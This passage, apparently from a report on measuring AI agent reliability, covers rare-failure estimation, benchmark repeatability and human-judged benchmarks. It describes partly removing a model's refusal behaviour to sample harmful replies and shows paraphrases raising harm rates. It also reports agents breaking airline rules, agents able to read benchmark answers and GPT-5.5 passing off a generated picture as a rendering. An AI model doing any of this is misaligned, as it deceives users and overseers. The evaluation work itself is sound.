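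To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they use importance sampling, which draws samples from a model that fails often and then corrects for the change. They build the unsafe model by finding the average difference between the target model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests, and partly removing it, so that the model refuses less often. A search over several settings, including how far to blend the unsafe model with the original, picks the version expected to give the steadiest estimates. A second model judges each reply. If $q(x)$ is the probability of reply $x$ under the unsafe model and $p(x)$ its probability under the original, the estimate from $k$ replies is

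$$\hat{p}_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. If half of the unsafe model's replies are harmful, and the original would write each of those 5,000 times less often, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

These estimates generally agreed with brute-force counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The counts are noisy at that level, because 10,000 samples contain only one such reply on average. Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose count was zero, so the comparison doesn't check their smallest estimates, one of which was five in a trillion.

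Next they had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request. It refused for four requests, leaving 309 requests and 7,725 paraphrases. Ordinary rewording changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the probability went from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who bounds the failure rate for one wording has therefore learned little about other wordings.

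Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a much easier problem than Jones and colleagues' forecasts, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the split appears to have put versions of the same request in both groups. The prediction also used only the distribution of observed risks, which assigns zero probability to any query riskier than the worst one in the test. Jones and colleagues' fitted line allows for such queries, so the two methods could be combined by using importance sampling to estimate the probabilities used to fit the line.

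### Where the forecasts break down

The main danger is a kind of query that the test doesn't contain. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test of a million randomly sampled prompts would probably include none of this type, so it couldn't measure how the tool handles them, while ten billion real prompts would include about a hundred.

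Schwarzer and Niekum tried Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one split, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, despite extrapolating only from 250 prompts to 2,050. If the tail is curved, the fitted line can also make the forecast too high or too low. Ten points from a small test may not reach the part of the tail that matters. Jones and colleagues admit this but suggest that forecasting for billions of queries needs "only slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and their forecasts of the worst query extrapolated at most about a thousandfold.

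All these methods also depend on a judge, whether a person or a program, to recognise failures. If the judge catches only a share $s$ of failures, a test in which it finds none bounds the true rate at $3/(sn)$, so missing half of them doubles the bound. When failures are rare, false alarms are a bigger problem than missed failures. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure.

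An unsafe copy of the model can also fail differently from the original. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate how often rare failures occur by tracking how the failure rate changes as they mix an unsafe model into the original. A reader objected that if the insult the unsafe model uses most is "numbskull", mixing it in won't make "buffoon" more common, so the method will miss such insults. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling only from the original model. They pause partly written replies, copy those that seem to be heading for a failure, drop some of the others, and adjust how much each remaining reply counts so that the estimate stays right on average. They can also reuse the samples if they later change the definition of a failure.

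Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they didn't test what happens when they don't. Strictly, a clean run is evidence only about the version of the tool, the instructions, the connected services and the mix of users that produced it. Suppose a tool has passed 30,000 runs, and then 1% of its users start attaching a new type of file on which it fails 5% of the time. The new files alone add 5 failures per 10,000 requests, five times the old upper bound. A new format in a database's replies can also add failures overnight. Attackers change their prompts when old ones stop working. When Schwarzer and Niekum used test prompts from only the mildest type of attack to forecast results for the other types, the squared error more than quadrupled. Companies can collect more representative runs through a staged release, but they need to start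 counting again after each important change.

### Ordinary task failures

The rule of three applies to any failure that a tester can recognise, whether it is a dangerous answer or a wrong flight time. The forecasting methods are less useful for ordinary errors. When failures are as common as GPT-4o's on τ-bench, a tester can count them directly. Tests of ordinary work also often include tasks that an agent never completes, like a third of those in METR's GPT-5 example. The worst failure probability in the test is then 1, so its score is infinite and there is nothing left to extrapolate. It would be more useful for a buyer to know what share of real requests the agent always fails.

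Even when ordinary failures are rare, they can cluster enough to make them easier to find. Kim and colleagues took school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. By learning which values led to more failures and sampling those more often, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate the failure rate with the same precision. On one problem, they compared models that were more than 99.9% accurate when taking the majority answer of 16 attempts, and the highest failure rate was 2.4 times the lowest. The sampling method worked because they knew every value that could vary and every correct answer, which is rarely the case for inputs such as customer emails.

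Reichherzer and colleagues come closer to real work with their tests of insecure code. They reverse the effect of the safety training until failures are common, measure the failure rate, and extrapolate back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. But on one task, importance sampling gave a rate more than 70 times too low, because none of the failing programs in the direct count appeared among the altered model's failures. The method needs token probabilities from two versions of the model, which a company that only rents access to a tool usually can't get. The tests also covered short pieces of code rather than agents. Angell and colleagues also studied single replies, and note that conversations would require simulating the user's response at each turn.

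### Frequency and severity

A failure rate counts a misplaced comma and a deleted database as one failure each. Suppose a tool makes a formatting error that costs $1 to fix in one of every 1,000 runs, and deletes $1 million worth of data in one of every million runs. The deletions are about one failure in a thousand, but they account for 99.9% of the cost. Halving the number of formatting errors would nearly halve the failure rate but reduce the cost by only about 0.05%.

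Averages hide this kind of error in training as well as in testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that training for good average performance leaves models prone to very bad outputs on a small number of rare inputs. Measuring the average cost of failures instead of their number doesn't help if the test is too small to include an expensive failure. The example tool loses about $1 a run on average, but a test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no deletions, and the estimated loss would then be about a tenth of a cent a run.

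Testers therefore need to report a separate rate, or at least a separate upper bound, for each level of severity. If a tool completes 10,000 runs without a deletion, the upper bound on its deletion rate is 3 in 10,000. If each deletion costs a million dollars, the average loss could still be as high as $300 a run.

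## Experiments that rerun and alter the same task

Researchers test an agent's consistency by running the same task several times under the same conditions. To test its robustness, they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the request or the format of a date, and see whether the agent still succeeds. When two supposedly identical runs end differently, the cause must be the model, the software that serves it, or something in the environment that the tester didn't control.

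### Variation at temperature zero

Output can vary even at temperature zero because computers round their sums, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, the total stays at 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

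Chip scheduling probably contributes little to the variation, though Rabanser and colleagues list it among the possible causes. A graphics chip computes many parts of a sum at once, and a common explanation for the changing order is that the chip adds the parts in whatever order they finish. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this explanation is mostly wrong. Multiplying the same two large matrices on one chip gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row, and none of the operations a language model normally uses to produce text needs to depend on which part finishes first.

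The order changes mainly because of other users. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core of the chip can work out whole sums alone. In a small batch that would leave cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts at the end. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits. The same requests in the same batches would produce the same replies, but users can't control who else is sending requests.

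To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", presumably because the two had almost equal scores. Both are correct, so the difference did no harm. Reasoning models seem especially prone to harmful divergences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in their early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change their accuracy. Changing the number or version of the chips can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

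To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a separate speed test, a server took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the best deterministic version, about 60% longer. The lab hadn't put much effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely available serving program, has since built on the lab's work. Companies that rent a model over the internet can't install these changes themselves and depend on the provider to offer them.

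Deterministic serving helps with debugging because a developer can reproduce a failure exactly, but it doesn't make the answer right. If the top-scoring token leads to the wrong booking, the agent will choose the wrong booking every time. The output is also repeatable only when the input is identical, and an agent's input includes everything its tools return. A new timestamp or a reordered list of search results changes the input and may change the answer.

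### Repeated runs of computer-use agents

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much randomness matters for agents that operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They used OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, on which the best agents now solve more tasks than the human testers did. One strong agent, GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

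The first step was to remove the randomness from three small open models by combining temperature zero with batch-independent operations. The share of tasks that the agent solved three times out of three (pass^3) rose from 13% to 18% for OpenCUA and from 15% to 21% for UI-TARS-1.5. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 22% to 17%, and the success rate on single runs fell too. All three models still solved far more tasks on an average run than they solved every time. UI-TARS-1.5, for example, had a 29% success rate on single runs, compared with 21% for pass^3. The two figures would have been equal if the model and the desktop had both been fully deterministic, so something other than the choice of tokens was still varying, probably small differences in what was on the screen when the agent looked. Making the agent reuse one written plan in every run reversed Qwen3-VL-8B's decline but brought little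 further improvement for the other two.

For stronger models, they compared several changes to the task. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 45% | 61% | 36% |
| Cosmetic changes to the environment | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| Clarified instructions | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| Up to five retries after a failure | 56% | 67% | 50% |
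| Up to five retries with specific feedback | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Cosmetic changes clearly hurt only Claude; GPT-5's drop could have been due to chance. Clearer instructions helped all three models, though Kimi improved mostly on tasks that it still didn't solve every time. Many OSWorld instructions can reasonably be read in several ways, but the grading script accepts only one. An agent that picks a different reading on each run therefore looks unreliable, even if it carries out each one competently.

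The gains from clarification are probably an upper limit on what a real user could achieve. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues consulted the grading script when rewriting the instructions, and the simulated user who gave feedback on failed attempts also had access to the grading results. Real users often don't know exactly what they want until they see a wrong result, and someone has to notice a failure before the task can be retried. A real user might have accepted some of the results that the script rejected, though. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also extracted a plan for each clarified task and refined it twice. This raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 58% to 65% and Kimi's from 38% to 42%, but left Claude's unchanged. Even in the study's best condition, more than a quarter of tasks failed at least once in three runs.

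### The Princeton study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton altered tasks in more ways and tested more models. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code, and an answer counts only if it matches the key. From τ-bench, they used 26 airline tasks and left out the other 24, in which another team had found faults.

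Each agent did every task five times unchanged. It also did the tasks in five paraphrased versions, with simulated tool failures, and with altered data formats. After finishing, it rated its confidence from 0 to 100. From all this, they calculated twelve scores between 0 and 1, which they group into four dimensions that recur in safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs agree;
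- robustness, or whether performance holds up when conditions change;
- predictability, or whether the agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

The central measure of consistency is outcome consistency,

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t - 1\right)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if they all end the same way, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks scores 1. An agent that solves every task 80% of the time would score 0.36 over a very large number of runs, but about 0.49 on average with only five, because a short series often looks steadier than it is. Even an agent that succeeds or fails by the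 toss of a coin averages 0.2.

The study's preprint got this calculation wrong. According to Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the old formula used a variance estimate that is always slightly too large for this purpose. Any task whose runs weren't unanimous therefore got a negative score, which the formula set to zero, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with three. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above. The preprint's outcome-consistency figures are too low because they only measure the share of tasks whose runs were unanimous.

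The corrected score is easier to interpret when converted to the chance that two runs of the same task end differently. For five runs per task, this chance is $\tfrac{5}{8}(1-C_{\text{out}})$, and pass^2, the chance that both runs succeed, is the accuracy minus half this chance. The next table applies these formulas to GAIA and τ-bench scores. The GAIA scores come from Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the τ-bench scores come from Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

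| Agent | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Two runs differ | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench | 21% | 0.76 | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60% | 0.80 | 13% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 80% | 0.83 | 11% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 47% | 0.73 | 17% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79% | 0.84 | 10% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 63% | 0.60 | 25% | 50% |

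On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had a one-in-four chance of switching between passing and failing when it repeated a task, more than twice its rate on τ-bench. Part of the difference may come from the live web, which can change between runs. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, was almost as consistent on τ-bench as models two years newer because it mostly failed the same tasks each time. Outcome consistency is therefore of little use to a buyer without the accuracy figure.

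The agents also took different routes to their answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that the types of action an agent used were much more alike from run to run than the order in which it used them, a pattern they call "what but not when". GPT-5.5 on GAIA scored 0.71 for action types and 0.53 for order. They take this as a sign of unstable planning, but the two scores come from different formulas, and the order score also drops when a run merely has extra steps, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with planning. GPT-5.5's resource score of 0.61 on GAIA means that its use of resources such as time and money typically varied between runs of a task by about half of the average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because they have fewer ways to attempt a task.

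### Faults, formats and paraphrases

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed or data formats changed. On GAIA, 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 99% of their accuracy when the researchers injected timeouts, server errors and similar faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.

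This fault test was milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or about 10%, so the agent would see only about 2% of its calls fail. The format changes were also moderate and left the content the same. In τ-bench, for example, *flight_number* became *flightNumber* and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents in use face bigger changes, such as a new version of a service or a rebuilt database. The high scores show that agents can cope with small disturbances, which older automation software often couldn't, but they don't show how an agent would handle a long outage.

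Paraphrasing the requests reduced accuracy more. GPT-4o rewrote each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. One version of a question about the population of the French capital began "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" On GAIA, robustness to paraphrasing ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, so it lost almost a third of its accuracy, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.88 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.91. Most recent models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ because a customer-service agent has few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to entirely different websites.

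A paraphrase can change the task by accident, which may help explain why agents handle a server error better than a casual tone. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of two of the study's authors, noticed that one rewrite had turned three checked bags into three bags in total. An agent that booked fewer checked bags after that change would have read the request correctly. The example came from a heavier level of rewriting than the one behind the main results, but the lighter rewrites could contain the same kind of error.

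### Whether agents know when they will fail

An agent that fails one time in five is much more useful if its confidence ratings help identify the failures. Rabanser and colleagues measure two properties of these ratings. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

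Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, while discrimination improved on τ-bench and stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence was a much poorer guide to when it was wrong, even though it was right far more often.

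An agent's calibration score can improve without the agent getting better at judging its own answers. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.73 for calibration and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89. If both had reported 90% confidence every time, they would have scored 0.70 and 0.90, because GPT-5.5's accuracy is closer to 90%. Discrimination also rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 wasn't just reporting a constant confidence. But for most models on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers improved accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

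### Broken rules

For the safety scores, GPT-4o checked the record of each τ-bench conversation for violations such as an unauthorised change to a booking or a skipped identity check. It found violations in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's tasks, 5% of GPT-5.2's and 6% of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation across models.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. For these three models, however, the worst violation in each affected task averaged between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but serious harm. With only 26 tasks, though, the study could easily have missed such a failure. GPT-4o, which acted as the judge, is also older than most of the models it was judging.

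### How much reliability has improved

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that this score improved only slightly over two years, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily. Princeton HAL adds that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

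How the score is built accounts for part of this. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate agent was right 17% of the time and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate was right 80% of the time and scored 0.85. An agent that fails the same tasks every time earns a high consistency score, and most robustness scores were already near the maximum, which left little room for improvement. It is fairer to compare how far each measure is from perfect. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had about half as many failures as GPT-5.2, and overall reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89, which removed about two-fifths of the shortfall. Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google shows that the change from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash halved the shortfalls in both accuracy and reliability on τ-bench. On GAIA, it removed about 60% of the shortfall in accuracy and 40% of the shortfall in reliability. So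 reliability lags behind accuracy on open-ended tasks, but by less than it appears from the raw scores.

### Longer tasks

GAIA and τ-bench tasks are mostly short. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in four groups by how long they take a person, from less than five minutes to more than two hours. The tasks were split equally among software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs.

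Since few runs of the longest tasks succeed completely, Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for finished subtasks. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Converting a long report may take a person hours of reading but need few extra steps from an agent, so human time is a poor measure of difficulty for such work. Some models also moved several places in the ranking between medium and very long tasks, so a buyer can't choose a model for long jobs from its results on shorter ones.

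Khanal and colleagues also report that success became more variable on long tasks for the strongest models. Their measure compares the variance of success rates across long tasks with the variance across short ones. It was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group. A strong model that solves half the long tasks has high variance across them even if it solves the same half every time, while a weak model that fails almost all of them has little. The result therefore isn't evidence that strong models are more erratic from run to run. The researchers treat a high value as a sign of capability.

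Some long runs ended in what Khanal and colleagues call a meltdown, in which the agent stops making coherent progress. They detect this from a sudden rise in the variety of tools the agent uses within a window of five steps. This method misses agents that repeat one failing call, because repetition reduces variety, though they count such loops as meltdowns too. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which they attribute to more ambitious plans. As a remedy, they tried a harness with added memory, but none of the ten models scored better with it on long tasks, and some scored worse.

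### The redundancy objection

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. The objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable holds, in their view, only for a model that is always right. They say present models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and they expect this to remain true as benchmarks get harder.

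Their own data partly support the objection. Averaged over both benchmarks, the six most reliable agents were also the six most accurate, so someone who knew only the accuracy figures could have made a good guess at the top group. Part of this overlap is built in, because the predictability score rises with accuracy for any agent that is always confident. But accuracy alone wouldn't have shown how consistent each agent was. On GAIA, an agent that was right 69% of the time had an outcome consistency of 0.84, while GPT-5.5, which was right 63% of the time, scored 0.60. Two runs of the same task ended differently 10% of the time for the first agent and 25% of the time for GPT-5.5, a far larger difference than the gap in accuracy would suggest.

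Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may get around an obstacle that would stop an agent that always takes the same one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can omit or give less weight to scores that don't suit their purpose. That seems right for scores that compare actions. It is harder to see why anyone would want a task to succeed only some of the time, since even a brainstorming tool should produce good ideas on every run, though the ideas may differ.

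Two benchmarks are also a narrow base for claims about agents in general. With 26 airline tasks, the standard error of GPT-5.5's 80% accuracy is about seven percentage points, so small differences between models on those tasks are not meaningful. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and plan to try others, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The choice of harness can matter a lot, because a fault in it can look like a trait of the model. When they audited their GAIA harness, they found that agents could get the answers from an accessible file or from copies of the benchmark online, and they blocked both. They also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every question with an Excel file, which made every agent perfectly consistent on those questions until they fixed it.

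## Experiments with stricter judges and real users

Most of the success rates so far came from programs that compared an agent's result with a stored answer or ran tests on it. These programs check only what their makers thought to write down, while a person who has to use the result can reject it for any reason. When researchers have had both programs and people judge the same work, the people have usually accepted much less of it.

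### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent succeeds if its change to the code passes unit tests. In a real project, a developer submits a change as a pull request, and the maintainers in charge of the code decide whether to merge it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models from 2024 and 2025, including 265 that had passed the tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

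Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the raw rate was 35 percentage points below the share of attempts that passed the tests, and the adjusted rate was 24 points below. These gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment.

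The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. They had one attempt, while human developers usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR also expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults. But the comparison was lenient in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally require. The maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks that a project usually runs on every change.

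Some of the rejected changes only broke the project's style rules, some damaged other code, and some didn't solve the problem even though they had passed the tests. Claude 4 Opus got few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only code quality problems, which are easier to fix. METR also estimated that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When it counted only models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so these data don't show whether the gap is widening.

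METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of these attempts had passed the tests but still needed repairs. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't correctly do what the task asked.

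METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair an attempt that had passed the tests, and 42 minutes to repair the average attempt. Doing the average task by hand took 78 minutes. The agent never produced an acceptable change, but on these figures it would still save time if the developer could read and understand its work in less than 36 minutes. The two projects have unusually high standards, and a developer writing a throwaway script could skip most of the repairs.

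### FrontierCode

The coding company Cognition has turned the maintainers' standard into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote them and spent over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer lists what a good change must do and marks some of the items as blockers, faults that would stop a merge. If $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$ (with the weights adding up to 1) and $x_i$ is 1 when the change satisfies it and 0 otherwise, then

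$$\text{score} = B\sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $B$ is 1 if the change clears every blocker and 0 if it doesn't. The average score can therefore never be higher than the pass rate, which is the share of runs that clear all the blockers.

The score combines several checks. Unit tests show whether the code works. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem. Another check limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model judges readability and style. A second tool adapts the unit tests to the agent's function names so that they don't reject a good solution for its naming.

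One task requires the agent to write a helper function that prints warnings and to use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the helper for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program's output was what the maintainer wanted. But if somebody later redirected the helper to a log file, the first line would go to the log and the rest would still go to the error output. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero. Many teams would have merged it, so the apparent size of the gap depends heavily on what the judge counts as a reason to reject a change.

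Models that do well on ordinary coding benchmarks have done far worse on FrontierCode. The table compares scores on FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks with scores on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses tests to grade solutions to real software problems. The SWE-Bench Pro scores and Fable 5's FrontierCode score come from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, and the other FrontierCode scores come from Lu and colleagues.

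| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |

The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their judges, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of stricter grading as METR's review does. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% across all 150 FrontierCode tasks. But the better models had a much larger proportional lead under the stricter judge. Fable 5 scored about one and a half times as high as Gemini on SWE-Bench Pro and six times as high on FrontierCode.

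Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The following month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The rise from 13.4% in June isn't a clean measure of progress, because Cognition revised the benchmark in between. Still, the jump from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 also suggests that models are quickly learning to meet maintainers' standards. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the blockers are reasonable. *FrontierCode 1.1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks for quality, labels the version before 2.0 "Not enough info".

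### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance work can be used to test agents outside programming, since a client either accepts a finished job or doesn't. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects cover 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of at least 25 hours and about $580 per project. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement. Human evaluators then compare it with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

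When *Remote Labor Index* introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The best result therefore rose from 6 of the 240 projects to 99 in just over a year. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached about 21% in the same comparison, so a buyer's choice of model made a twofold difference.

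Some of the rise came from better harnesses. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety ran each model in its developer's own coding agent, on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, for up to 24 hours per project. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The Center added the second agent because agents tend to overrate their own work. A company that puts the same model into a simpler harness shouldn't expect the same results.

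The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge. The judge, itself a strong agent, opened both versions of the work and decided whether a client would accept the one made by the agent being tested. The center tuned the judge on four earlier agents until its acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' rate of about 3%, but the judge accepted far too much of the work from two newer models.

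| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom as a 3D model and produce realistic pictures of it. It built a crude, misshapen model and made the attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which current AI agents do poorly. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so a developer could use one to compare two versions of a tool. But its absolute scores would mislead anyone deciding whether to trust the tool with a client's work.

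The index also shows why a tool can remain unreliable even as its success rate rises quickly. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best automation rate rose more than 16-fold, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, about a quarter of one of Karpathy's nines. For the best agent's work to be acceptable 99% of the time, its failure rate would have to fall by another factor of 59. The automation rate is also an average, so a client can't tell from it whether a second run of a successful project would succeed too.

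Clients also can't use a project's length to judge whether it is safe to give to an agent. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. METR's time horizons, which are based on software tasks, therefore don't apply to this kind of work.

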